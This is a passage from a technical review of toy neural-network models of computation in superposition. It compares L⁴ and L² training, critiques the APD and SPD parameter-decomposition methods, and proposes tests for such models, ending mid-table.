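About 95 per cent of this minimum error comes from outputs that should be zero. The L⁴ network's mean squared error is about one-fourteenth of the naive solution's on the feature's own output, but at least 38 per cent higher over all outputs. The claim of low error is therefore correct for the outputs of active features but wrong for the total squared error, at least on one-hot inputs.

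The factor of 28 in the L⁴ loss includes the errors on inactive outputs, but they contribute little because each is small. A typical one is about 0.08, or a tenth of the correct output. Its fourth power is about 0.00004, whereas an ignored feature with value 1 contributes 1. The trained network makes many small errors instead of a few large ones, which lowers its L⁴ loss.

The true total is probably not much above the minimum. Borobia and colleagues trained similar networks with L⁴ loss, rescaled every slope to 1, and measured how strongly the features interfere. With 50 neurons, the sum of the squared false values was less than 3 per cent above the theoretical minimum. If the same holds for Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, its loss per feature on one-hot inputs is about 0.118. This figure is approximate because the measurement treats the layer as linear, ignoring the ReLU's effect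 on the small negative weights.

### Why the response is too weak

The L⁴ network's output for an active feature is systematically too low, as in the original model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim likewise explain this as a way to limit interference. We can test this explanation by using the inequality above to predict the slope.

Suppose that every feature has the same slope s. The squared false values that an active feature of value 1 causes must then add up to at least s². If they are spread as evenly as possible over the 99 other outputs, each has size s/√99. For a loss with exponent q, the total error is

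(1 − s)^q + 99 (s/√99)^q.

For q = 2, this is (1 − s)² + s², which is smallest at s = ½. The total is then ½, the same as for the naive solution. For q = 4, it is (1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99, which is smallest at s = 0.82. The measured slope of 0.81 supports the explanation, although the estimate assumes one-hot inputs and perfectly even false values.

The same calculation for the other exponents shows how total squared error increases when the loss punishes large errors more heavily:

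| Exponent of the loss | Predicted slope | Loss per feature (L/p) at that slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.118 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.127 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.131 |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report a slope only for L⁴ loss, so the rows for the other exponents above 2 are untested predictions.

### Embedded and resized versions

When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim restored the original 1000-dimensional embedding, still without the residual connection, training found the same solution. The spread of errors was again 0.031, the codewords had five to seven neurons, and 99.9 per cent of the codeword swaps succeeded. The three fitted numbers a, b and c were within 1 per cent of those in the main version. Reading the output with the exact pseudoinverse of the embedding instead of its transpose changed the loss by less than 1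 per cent. So the low loss does not depend on this embedding, whereas in the original model it did.

An embedding with only 50 dimensions had more effect, raising the coefficient of variation to 0.20. This is probably because it forces every neuron's input weights into the same random 50-dimensional subspace, which will generally not contain a good set of sparse codewords, whereas a 1000-dimensional embedding lets the neurons read any combination of the 100 features.

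A much larger network, with 1000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding, had a coefficient of 0.06. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only the spread of errors for both resized versions, and describe the results as indications of superposition, not confirmation.

Borobia and colleagues provide more evidence about size from 400 small networks with 50 to 400 neurons and two or four features per neuron. For each set of input weights, they asked how many on-or-off features can be active at once while a linear test still detects every feature reliably. The test applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the neurons' inputs, before the ReLU. With 50 neurons and 100 features, the weights trained with L⁴ loss allow four active features and random weights allow three. After training with L² loss, the test fails for at least one feature as soon as two are active, as expected if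 the network ignores some features.

At p = 0.02, about 5 per cent of inputs have more than four active features. The limit of four is a worst case, so the test may still work on many of those inputs. The limit also applies to on-or-off features, whereas the networks trained on continuous ones.

Random weights came within 2 per cent of the minimum interference when Borobia and colleagues gave them the best possible read-out, so low total interference is not a sign that a network has learned anything. Training increases the number of features that the network can reliably tell apart, but the relative advantage over random weights shrinks as the networks grow. The underlying measure, before rounding down to whole features, is 42 per cent higher for trained networks than for random weights with 50 neurons and 18 per cent higher with 400. Every network trained for the same 50,000 steps, so the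 advantage may have shrunk because the largest networks needed more training.

The contrast between L⁴ and L² loss persisted with four features per neuron, though fewer features could be active together. With 100 neurons, the number fell from six to four. Doubling p from 0.01 to 0.02 during training made almost no difference with 50 neurons and slightly worsened the result with 200.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained and evaluated their network only at p = 0.02, so these measurements don't show how accurately its outputs approximate ReLU functions as more features become active. Evaluating it over a range of sparsities, as Bhagat and colleagues did with their networks, would show how quickly interference increases its errors.

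## What parameter decomposition finds in these models

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components. Braun and colleagues say that the components should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), that the network should need only a few of them for any one input (minimality), and that each should be as simple as possible (simplicity). They call components with these properties the network's mechanisms. For example, a network may use many neurons across several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. Removing the weights that store this fact should change the output only on inputs where the network uses it.

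Minimality and simplicity both come from the idea that the best description is the shortest. To describe what the network does on one input, one has to list the active components. If there are C components in total, naming one takes log₂ C bits, and specifying its role takes α more bits for each unit of rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that it reads from, and a component's rank is the sum over its matrices. The length of the description is then

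Σ (log₂ C + α × rank),

summed over the active components. A larger α favours many simple components over a few complicated ones.

### APD on the original model

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) turns the three properties into three losses. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. For minimality, APD estimates each component's effect on the outputs for a given input by multiplying its weights by the outputs' gradients. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components, and the loss measures how far the output is from the original network's output. The simplicity loss penalizes high rank in the active components. On the compressed-computation model, Braun and colleagues added a loss for matching the neurons' values after the ReLU.

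The experimenter must choose how many components can be active. APD applies this limit to a whole batch, so inputs with many active features can use more components than others. At p = 0.01 an average input has one active feature, which suggests a limit of one component per input. Braun and colleagues chose 1.28 per input so that almost no batch would have more active features than active components. They started with 130 components because they needed 100, and some usually stop responding to any input during training.

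For each of the 100 features, APD found a component that used roughly the same neurons as the original network, though with smaller contributions. To test whether the components worked separately, Braun and colleagues set feature 42 to 1 and removed a random half of the components, repeating this 10,000 times. The output barely changed when the component for feature 42 remained. On ordinary inputs, removing unrelated components also raised the error only a little, while removing the components for the active features raised it a lot.

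But the separation was imperfect. Some components also contained part of a second function, so removing one of them could cause a large error when the second feature was active.

Other functions were spread over several components. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one component on one-hot inputs, the error was large for a noticeable share of the features. They attribute this to the limit of 1.28. A batch of 2,048 inputs has about 2,048 active features, but APD had to activate 2,621 components, so it used the extra ones to split up functions. Lowering the limit to 1 reduced the splitting, but more components then contained two complete functions.

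An intermediate limit might have worked better. The number of active features in a batch of 2,048 has a standard deviation of only about 45, so a limit of 1.1 would be high enough for almost every batch. The paper mentions batches of 256 when explaining the 1.28 limit, and the larger margin makes more sense at that size, but its training settings list a batch size of 2,048.

In the two-layer version, APD started with 200 components and again found a single component for most functions, each using neurons from both layers. More components contained two functions than in the one-layer case. Restricting every matrix in a component to rank one prevented this and almost completely stopped functions from being split between components.

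### Learning what can be removed

Braun and colleagues point out that a decomposition can satisfy faithfulness and minimality without describing the network. For example, all components but one could be small expert networks unrelated to how the original works, while the last contains whatever makes the sum correct. One expert is enough for any input, so the last component never has to be active. To exclude such cases, they require that removing inactive components, partly or fully and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. Checking every combination would take too long, so APD relies on its gradient-based estimates.

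Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in June 2025, checks random combinations instead. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For each piece, a very small network predicts its causal importance g on the current input, a number between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

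m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full, while one with g = 0.95 keeps at least 95 per cent of its strength. SPD trains the pieces to reproduce the original output despite this random weakening, and a penalty on g pushes it to mark as many as possible as unimportant. The experimenter no longer sets the number of active components, but still has to choose the size of the penalty.

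SPD works well on the 2022 storage model, where the correct pieces are the columns of the weight matrix. APD had found the right directions, but its components were about 11 per cent too short with five features in two dimensions and 7 per cent too short with 40 features in ten. SPD's errors were about 1 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the model. An identity matrix treats all directions alike, so it should remain a single mechanism however many features pass through it. APD failed on both the smaller and larger versions of this modified model, while SPD found the expected pieces in both. In the smaller one, these were five pieces for the features and two for the two-dimensional identity.

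On the compressed-computation model, SPD split the input matrix W_in into 100 pieces, one for each feature. When only one feature was active, with value 0.75, only its own piece was important. SPD split the output matrix W_out into 50 pieces, the smallest number that can add up to a matrix of rank 50, and many of them were important whichever feature was active. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat these 50 pieces as a single mechanism that carries all the neurons' values back to the residual stream.

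This contradicts APD, which had split W_out into about 100 parts, roughly one per function. It also contradicts half of Sharkey's description in his interview that month. If SPD is right, the components read the features separately but do not write to the outputs separately.

Finding 100 input mechanisms in the one-layer model is weak evidence, because SPD started with exactly 100 pieces per matrix. The deeper models are more convincing because SPD started with more pieces than features and still found one input mechanism per feature. It found 100 in the two-layer model, starting from 400 pieces per matrix, and 102 in the three-layer model, starting from 500. The output matrices again acted as a single mechanism, now spread over all layers. However, these results depended on the random seed.

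### Whether the output matrix is one mechanism

Bushnaq and colleagues prefer SPD's decomposition because its pieces do not contain parts of a second function, its neuron contributions are much closer to those of the original network, and it better fits their theory of computation in superposition.

The comparison of neuron contributions is not entirely fair to APD. A neuron's contribution is the product of a reading strength and a writing strength. For APD, both strengths came from the same component. For SPD, only the reading strength came from a single piece, and the writing strength came from the complete output matrix. SPD therefore had to match only one of the two factors, so its better score doesn't show that the output matrix should stay whole.

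A stronger argument, which neither paper gives, compares the inputs of the two matrices. W_in takes its input from the residual stream, where the 100 features have linearly independent directions. For each feature, some direction is therefore orthogonal to the other 99 feature directions but not to its own. A piece of W_in that reads only along this direction outputs zero when its feature is inactive, so removing it then has no effect.

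W_out takes only 50 neuron values as input. If one of its parts belongs to feature 1 and contributes nothing when any other single feature is active, that part must output zero for the neuron patterns of all 99 other features. Those patterns span all 50 dimensions, so the part must output zero for every pattern, including feature 1's. W_out therefore cannot be split exactly by function, whatever the rank of the parts.

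An approximate split has a large cost if its parts have rank one. Let a_i be the pattern of neuron values that feature i produces, and give each feature a part (W_out a_i)v_iᵀ, which writes the correct output pattern for that feature at a fraction v_i · a_i of its full strength. The 100 parts add up to W_out only if

Σ a_i v_iᵀ = I,

where I is the 50 by 50 identity matrix. Comparing the sums of the diagonal entries on both sides shows that the 100 fractions add up to 50. On average, each part can supply only half of its feature's output, and the rest has to come from parts that belong to other features.

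This agrees with what happened when Bushnaq and colleagues made the importance penalty too large. SPD then split W_out into roughly one piece per feature, but the importance values dropped far below 1 and the reconstruction errors were high. APD could partly avoid the limit because its components could have a higher rank and some of its 130 components could be left over to correct the sum. Its decomposition can therefore reproduce the outputs fairly well without being a natural way to divide the matrix.

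Bushnaq and colleagues think APD went wrong because its limit on active components was poorly chosen. A shared output mechanism has to be active on every input with an active feature, which is 63 per cent of inputs. If each active feature also needs an input component, the average is 1.63 components per input, well above the limit of 1.28. But negative features hardly activate the neurons on their own. If inputs without a positive feature need no components, the average falls to about 1.1, which is within the limit.

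The simplicity loss may have mattered more. With one active feature, a component that has rank one in each matrix takes 2α + log₂ C bits to describe, while an input component plus a shared output component of rank 50 takes 51α + 2 log₂ C bits. APD's objective therefore strongly favours splitting W_out, even though the parts reproduce the output less well, so a higher limit might not have changed the result.

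### The objection that SPD finds nothing

In an online discussion of the SPD paper, a reader objected that the method seemed to do nothing. SPD handles one matrix at a time, and a single matrix is a linear map, so the reader argued that SPD can only find a set of independent input directions or return the whole map. In the compressed-computation model, it found independent input directions for W_in, where the features hardly interfere, and returned the whole map for W_out, where the interesting sharing should be.

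Bushnaq replied that the pieces depend on how the network uses the matrix, including any ReLUs that follow it. If a layer applies one linear map to everything, he would want SPD to return that map. He had once expected networks to write each circuit's result back separately too, but doing so adds a lot of noise. Linda Linsefors had corrected this mistake in his earlier theory, and the SPD paper acknowledges her help in interpreting this model.

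The reader also suspected that SPD could not find more pieces than the larger of a matrix's two dimensions. Bushnaq was fairly confident that it could and mentioned a preliminary result from a very small language model, but he acknowledged that none of the paper's toy models showed this directly.

Bushnaq's defence of the output result is sound, given that an exact split by function is impossible. But the reader was right about the input result. Another participant pointed out that because the 100 embedding directions are linearly independent, 100 rank-one pieces can always reproduce W_in exactly, even if its weights are random. SPD still has to find these pieces, which tests its training procedure, but finding them reveals little about what the network has learned.

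The naive solution would give a different result. Its input weights for the 50 features it ignores are zero, so it would have only 50 useful input pieces, and each feature it handles would need only one output piece. SPD's result is therefore good evidence that the network uses all the features and spreads them over many neurons, but Braun and colleagues had already shown this by measuring the responses and neuron contributions directly.

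### Testing a method without a known answer

Braun and colleagues wrote that APD had identified the "ground truth mechanisms" of this model up to a small error. Bushnaq and colleagues later wrote much the same about SPD, although the two methods give different results for half of the trainable weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they were originally unsure what the mechanisms in W_out were and used SPD's result to decide the correct answer, so this test can't show that SPD is right.

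*Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary from Goodfire, where the SPD team now works, acknowledges that the team had "only tested it on models where we know what to look for". That overstates what they knew about the compressed-computation model. They knew the 100 target functions, but not how the network produced its outputs.

Bhagat and colleagues showed that the network's advantage came from fitting the mixing term. The evaluation could easily miss this because the neuron contributions for feature 1 include only the path from input 1 to output 1. They leave out what the same neurons write to the other 99 outputs, where the mixing appears. The low-rank estimate for the original network implies that, when a single feature is active, about half of the layer's squared response falls on those other outputs. A component can therefore match all the contributions for its intended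 function even though the evaluation has not checked about half of what it does.

The 100 components may be correct, but they do not show that the network computes 100 clean ReLU functions. A component of W_in that responds to feature 1 affects both the ReLU of feature 1 and the mixing terms that depend on feature 1, and there may be no good reason to separate these effects. Neither paper reports a control with an untrained network of the same shape, which would be useful because that network's input matrix also splits into 100 pieces.

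Knowing the answer can also influence which settings researchers choose. If the importance penalty was too small, several input pieces were important for each feature, and if it was too large, SPD split the output matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing a value that keeps the reconstruction error small and lets importance values reach 1. This doesn't require knowing the answer. But they also suggest choosing settings that recover mechanisms already known to be in the network. That is sensible when exploring a new model, but recovering those mechanisms is then not evidence that the method works.

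Braun and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, each with its own ten neurons and a switch to turn it on. APD mostly separated the four sets of weights, but it moved some weights into the wrong components and added others that the network did not contain. The researchers describe the published run as cherry-picked from many. Because the correct decomposition is known, this network shows APD's weaknesses much more clearly than the compressed-computation model does, but it can't test how APD handles shared neurons because no neuron belongs to more than one function.

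*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, applies VPD, a newer adversarial method from 2026, to language models. Parameter decomposition is intended for language models, but their true mechanisms are unknown, so they can't replace a small network with a known answer as a test.

### What the L⁴ model offers as a test

The network trained on L⁴ loss has no mixing term, and researchers can read its codewords from the weights without APD or SPD. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim planned to test parameter decomposition on this network, but no such decomposition seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

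When one positive feature is active, only the neurons in its codeword fire. If SPD gives each neuron its own output piece, it can remove the pieces for all silent neurons without changing the output. Only the codeword neurons' pieces, five to seven of the 50, should then be important. This result would differ from both APD's split by function and the single mechanism that SPD found in the original model.

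| Network | Useful input pieces | Output pieces needed for one positive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Naive solution (predicted) | 50 | 1 for a handled feature, 0 for an ignored one |
| Original model (SPD's result) | 100 | Many of 50, treated as one mechanism |
| L⁴ model (predicted) | 100 | 5 to 7 of 50 |

The output side is the informative part of this test, because a method would fail there if it always returned the whole matrix or always looked for one part per function. The input matrix could again be split into 100 pieces whatever the weights were, and each piece would automatically connect to the neurons in its feature's codeword. The version with the 1000-dimensional embedding is better because the method then has to find the features' directions.

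The known answer is incomplete because the codewords do not explain every detail of the weights. If a decomposition differed from the codewords on which neurons a feature uses, the method would probably be wrong. A difference in the exact size of a weight would be harder to judge. The experimenters should also choose the importance penalty before comparing the pieces with the codewords, so that they cannot adjust it until the expected answer appears.

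## What a toy model must show to count as computation in superposition

The 2025 network beat the naive score only because of the mixing term in its targets. Shi and colleagues conclude that anyone comparing losses also needs to check the mechanism behind them. The history of these models suggests seven tests of the task, the score and the mechanism.

### The targets and the score to beat

The targets should contain only the intended functions, because a network can lower its loss by learning anything else they contain. Any fixed path from input to output, such as a residual connection, can hide extra terms in the targets. Experimenters can find these terms by rearranging the formula for the error, as Bhagat and colleagues did.

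The loss to beat should be the lowest that any network can reach without sharing neurons, and this limit needs a proof. To prove it for L⁴ loss, suppose that each of the 50 neurons reads a single feature. Then at least 50 features have no neuron, so the outputs for those features cannot depend on the features' values and can do no better than the best constant. At p = 0.02 that constant is about 0.12, which gives 63 per cent of the naive solution's loss. The loss that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured is about one-eighteenth of this limit, so their network must share neurons.

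Sharing is still not enough, because a network can pair up features and beat the naive L⁴ loss without distinguishing the two features in a pair. It is also useful to compare the model with a network that has random input weights and a trained read-out, which shows how much of the result comes from training the neurons. Experimenters should also repeat each run from several random starts. Shi and colleagues point out that Bhagat and colleagues' curves come from single runs without error bars, whereas the L⁴ results cover ten starts.

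### False values on inactive outputs

The score must also count errors on outputs that should be zero, because otherwise a single neuron can appear to compute many functions. Suppose one feature is active at a time and the loss counts only that feature's output. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀) and sends its value to every output then has zero loss on all 100 functions. If the active feature has value 1, the squared errors on the other 99 outputs add up to 99, but the loss ignores them.

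Researchers disagreed about a loss of this kind in 2025. Two of them had trained a linear network to compress 100 features into two dimensions and read them out. Each input had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1, and the other features could be active with values up to 0.1. The loss was the squared error on the target's output alone. After training, all 100 features had some direction in the plane. In a run where each of the other features was active 95 per cent of the time, the trained network gave the right feature the largest output for 31 of the 100 one-hot inputs. When no other features were active during training, it could easily do this for more than 50. The two researchers argued that superposition does not always need a nonlinearity.

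A critic replied that ignoring inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy, because a network has to read its features with little interference as well as store them. The critic's team had run into the same problem with almost the same loss while developing APD. The researchers agreed that their setting differed from the usual one, but thought real networks might have an effective way of handling a lot of interference. They also noted that cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, uses only the probability of the correct class.

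The comparison with cross-entropy is weak. A softmax divides by a sum over all classes, so raising a wrong output lowers the correct class's probability and increases the loss. In the two-dimensional network, raising a wrong output does not change the loss. The critic is right about computation in superposition, where the difficulty is keeping 100 results separate. The experiment shows only that many directions fit in a plane if nothing penalizes their overlap.

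### Inputs with several active features

Tests on one-hot inputs miss the errors that arise when active features cancel or add up in a shared neuron. Experimenters should evaluate a trained network at several sparsities without retraining it and report errors separately for inputs with one, two, three or more active features.

They should also report more than an average. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a layer of threshold units that reads a vector storing many on-or-off features along random directions. Each unit must compute the AND of one pair of features. They compare two standards, that the expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero and that the probability of every output being correct approaches one. If the number of active features grows much more slowly than the total number, the first standard requires twice as much width as the second.

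The two standards differ because the units read the same stored features, so their errors tend to occur together. In one simulation, every output was correct in all 4,096 random draws of a code and an input, although the calculated average number of errors per draw was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Extremely rare draws with enormous numbers of errors dominate that average. Conversely, the layer can make a mistake on most inputs even when the expected fraction of wrong outputs is below 10⁻²¹, because there are so many outputs.

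Li and colleagues recommend recording how often the whole output is correct, the exact expected number of errors, the number of errors in a failed draw, and the margin of correctness for the output closest to failing. The margin is informative even if no draw fails. For continuous outputs like those of the L⁴ network, the nearest equivalent is the distribution of the largest error on each input.

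### Interventions, hand-built copies and larger networks

An intervention on the weights or activations is most useful when the proposed mechanism and its rivals predict different results. The codeword swap test distinguishes them poorly, and silencing one neuron would be more informative. In the L⁴ network, this should lower the outputs of the 10 to 12 features that use the neuron by roughly a fifth each, whereas in the naive solution it would remove one function completely and leave the others unchanged. For networks that compute ANDs, Li and colleagues propose fitting a reading direction to each feature and using these directions to predict which inputs the network will get wrong.

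A network built by hand from the explanation should come close to the trained network's loss. If it doesn't, the explanation probably leaves out something important. The network that Bhagat and colleagues built from the mixing matrix doesn't meet this standard, but the best hand-designed code for the L⁴ task comes within 12 per cent of the trained network's loss.

The result should also hold in larger networks, preferably at a rate predicted in advance. Borobia and colleagues made such a prediction for a measure of how many on-or-off features can be active before a linear test fails. From L⁴ networks with 50, 100 and 200 neurons, they predicted a value of 10.79 at 400 neurons, recorded the prediction and then measured 10.51. The trained networks' lead over random weights, counted in features, was less regular and peaked at 200 neurons.

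### A network that computes every pairwise AND

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on 100 on-or-off inputs, usually with exactly three active. A layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and a linear read-out had to compute the AND of every pair, which is 4,950 different functions.

The loss was the root mean squared error, weighted so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs contributed equally as groups. When three inputs are active, 4,656 pairs contain none of them, 291 contain one and 3 contain two. An error on a pair with no active input therefore counts about 1/1,550 as much as an error on a pair with two.

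In the trained network, each neuron's input weights take only two values, for example 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups. Let A be the typical value of neurons that read both inputs with the positive weight, C the value of those that read both with the negative weight, and B₁ and B₂ the values of the two mixed groups. If every neuron has a constant of 0.05 and no other input is active, the groups behave as follows:

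| Active inputs in the pair | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. Every neuron contributes to every output, and the read-out averages over many neurons to reduce the noise from other active inputs. Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise grows with the square of the number of active inputs and shrinks in proportion to the number of neurons. Ten active inputs would cause about 11 times the variance of three. With about ten or more active inputs, training begins to tend towards degenerate solutions, especially in narrow networks. One of them outputs roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. If the output has no constant, this is the best multiple of the sum under this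 weighting.

A suitable baseline would use 100 neurons to pass the inputs through and the other 900 to compute one AND each. With the inputs passed through, every output could use their best weighted sum plus a constant. The baseline's weighted mean squared error would be about 0.045, which is a root mean squared error of about 0.21. A trained network that beats this score gains something from sharing neurons.

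Being able to read an AND from a layer does not show that training put it there. In an earlier forum post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas froze random input weights and trained only the read-out, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues had already proved that suitable random layers make all pairwise ANDs readable.

Newgas also found that the network spread each AND over all neurons even when it had one neuron for every pair. A shortage of neurons cannot explain the sharing in that case, because an exact solution with dedicated neurons existed. Newgas attributes the sharing to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours spreading out a computation.

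The learned circuit is dense, unlike the sparse one Hänni and colleagues constructed. But this difference is weak evidence about large networks. In Newgas's version of the construction, a neuron connects to each input with probability log² m/√d, where m is the number of inputs and d the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this probability is 0.67 with natural logarithms, so the construction would not be sparse at this size either.

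### A network that resembles a Bloom filter

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a one-layer ReLU network to produce a probability distribution over a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. Each input is a weighted sum of the vectors for a few randomly chosen tokens, with random positive weights. The target distribution gives those tokens equal probability and all others zero. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output distribution is from the target.

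A Bloom filter stores a set compactly. It gives each item a few positions in a list, which together are called the item's hash, and marks the positions of every item it stores. It accepts an item if all of that item's positions are marked. It never rejects a stored item, but it accepts another item by mistake if the stored items have marked every position in its hash. For example, if 30 per cent of positions are marked and each hash has eight positions, the probability of such a mistake is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000.

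The trained network has the same pattern in its weights. Each token has large positive input weights on a small, apparently random set of neurons. The hidden layer brings the neurons covered by active tokens to almost the same level, however many active tokens share them. The output weights then favour tokens whose neurons are all covered. The large output weights are in exactly the same positions as the large input weights.

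Gibson also examined the network's mistakes. In rare cases the network gives an extra token about the same probability as the correct ones, and in those cases the token's hash is completely covered. Tokens with one position uncovered receive much less. This is good evidence for the mechanism because it explains which mistakes occur. Gibson does not claim a complete explanation, since the network's probabilities are more uniform than one would expect from the variation in its weights.

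Errors here are rare and large, while the L⁴ network's are constant and small. The softmax also provides some of the nonlinearity by turning a gap between scores into a near-zero probability. Training the same network without its hidden layer would show how much the ReLU neurons add.

### A network that memorizes names

A third network, from 2026, was trained to recognize the names of eight famous athletes. Its 16 inputs are eight first names and eight last names, with one of each active. A single output classifies the pair as famous or not. The network has six neurons, fewer than the number of athletes.

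Its builders first constructed a solution by hand. Each neuron fires for four of the athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. The output accepts a name only if all three fire, which excludes non-famous pairs because they activate fewer than three. The athletes share neurons, and the number of neurons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of names, with twelve being enough for 64 names.

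The trained network used this method in only some of its neurons. The others worked in pairs, and each pair gave every first name a score and its matching last name the opposite score. For example, Babe has 1 and Ruth −1, while Peyton has 2 and Manning −2. The scores of a correct name add up to zero, whereas those of Peyton Ruth add up to 1. The two neurons compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), where z is the sum, and a positive output from either one counts against the name.

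A second network was built to use only this method. It needs two neurons for any number of names, provided no name occurs in more than one pair. Training can also reach this solution, but does so reliably only with a favourable start or other help.

The second network stores many facts without computation in superposition. It has one output, and its two neurons compute the absolute value of one number. So having fewer neurons than facts does not show that neurons are shared between functions. The method needs more precision as names are added, because more names in the same range of scores leave smaller gaps between them. Li and colleagues make a related point about AND functions. If the inputs do not have to be stored along linear directions, twice as many numbers as there are active features can encode every pairwise AND, however many features there are in total.

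### The tests applied to six networks

In the following table, "open" means that the published experiments don't settle the question.

| Test | 2025 model | Clean L² version | L⁴ model | Pairwise AND | Bloom filter | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets contain only the intended functions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beats the best network without sharing | Not on clean targets | No | Yes, by a factor of about 18 | Open | Open | No, two neurons are enough |
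| Score counts inactive outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, small errors lightly | Yes, each one lightly | Yes | Only one output |
| Several sparsities and several active features | Yes | Yes | Only p = 0.02 | Yes, degenerate from about ten active | Partly | Always two active inputs |
| Interventions | Yes, inconclusive | Unnecessary, weights are clear | Swap test with one active feature | Random input weights | Mostly observation | Noise added to weights |
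| Hand-built copy | Higher loss | Yes | Within 12 per cent | Partly | Partly | Mixture of two methods |
| Larger networks | Open | Still fails at 400 neurons | Partly, up to 500 neurons | Same circuit at most widths | Predicted from theory | Two neurons for any number |

The L⁴ model does best on the baseline and the hand-built copy. Its main gaps are in the tests with several active features, where sharing neurons is hardest. The pairwise-AND model has been tried on a wider range of inputs, but needs a better baseline. Newgas also mostly trained a separate network for each number of active inputs, the same practice that made the original model's sparsity results hard to interpret.

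### Trained examples before 2026

Elhage and colleagues presented an absolute-value network under the heading of computation in superposition in 2022, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's claim that Gibson's network was the first trained example is too strong. Newgas's network came out in July 2025. Shi and colleagues mention another example from 2025, in which Adler and colleagues trained two-layer networks on AND formulas and found signs of shared channels in the weights.

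The claim that the L⁴ model was among the first trained examples can be partly defended. The 2022 network had a ReLU on each output, and Newgas describes its computation as largely trivial. Much of the performance of Newgas's own network comes from the read-out. The L⁴ model was the first of these to combine an elementwise task, equally important features, purely linear outputs and a hand-built copy with nearly the same loss, though this is a narrower claim than the original.

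The disagreement is also about definitions. Newgas reserves "computation in superposition" for networks whose inputs are already stored in superposition, and uses "compressed computation" for having too few neurons. Under that definition, neither Newgas's network nor the main L⁴ model is an example of computation in superposition, because each input has its own coordinate. Braun and colleagues had earlier used a different criterion, whether the solution depends on sparse inputs. Authors who use either term should say whether they mean inputs stored in superposition, shared neurons or dependence on sparsity.

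### How accurate each output must be

The strictest answer is the limit ε that Hänni and colleagues place on the worst-case error. It has a good reason behind it, because a later layer can rely on such a guarantee and build on the result. But small networks cannot meet it for small ε. Borobia and colleagues show that with 100 features and 50 neurons, the largest false value must be at least 0.10 times the response of the feature it is compared with. If no error may exceed ε when one feature has the value 1, that response is at least 1 − ε, so

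ε ≥ 0.1005(1 − ε),  which gives  ε ≥ 0.091.

No choice of weights can do better with this architecture. The L⁴ network outputs about 0.81 when it should output 1, so its error is at least 0.19, about twice the limit. The naive solution's largest error is 1. A standard of ε = 0.01 would exclude every network of this size and make comparing them pointless.

A relative standard requires only that a network that shares neurons outperform every network that does not. This directly tests whether sharing is useful, but the result depends on the loss. The L⁴ network easily beats the non-sharing baseline on the fourth power of the error but loses to it on squared error. Experimenters could choose a loss that gives the answer they want, so they should name the loss in advance and explain why large errors matter more than small ones in the task.

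The most practical standard depends on how later layers use the outputs. If a later layer uses only whether a feature is active, a threshold can remove small false values. If it uses the feature's size, small true values are a problem because the layer can't reliably distinguish them from false ones. In the L⁴ network, a typical false value is about 0.08 when another feature has the value 1, and a true value of 0.1 produces an output of about the same size.

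The relative standard seems best for deciding whether a toy model shows computation in superposition, since it concerns the benefit of sharing. The size of the errors then determines how much we can learn from the model about networks with many layers. By these standards, the L⁴ network computes 100 rough approximations, which may or may not be accurate enough for further computation.

### One switch or many

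Another dispute about the definition is whether the original model's behavior on one-hot inputs counts as computing 100 ReLU functions. On these inputs, a layer with non-negative input weights acts as a single switch in front of a 50-dimensional linear code.

The argument for counting the switched code as computation in superposition is that a definition based on functions should depend only on inputs and outputs. ReLU(x) passes positive values and blocks negative ones. On one-hot inputs, every output of the switched code has this shape, which no linear network can produce.

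The argument against counting this as computation in superposition is that the switch makes one decision for all features, so a single yes-or-no signal could replace all the ReLUs. Beyond that, the layer only has to store 100 directions in 50 dimensions. The apparent success also depends on one-hot inputs, whereas the definition refers to sparse inputs in general. At p = 0.02, when one feature is active, at least one other is also active 86 per cent of the time.

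The second argument is stronger. Computing ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) means being able to pass one and block the other, and a single switch cannot do that. This suggests a simple test with two overlapping features of opposite sign. Hold x₁ at 0.8 and lower x₂ from 0 to −1, using a pair of features that share at least one neuron. The following table compares an idealized code that has one switch and no other errors with codewords of five neurons that share one:

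| x₂ | Correct outputs | One switch for the layer | Codewords sharing one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
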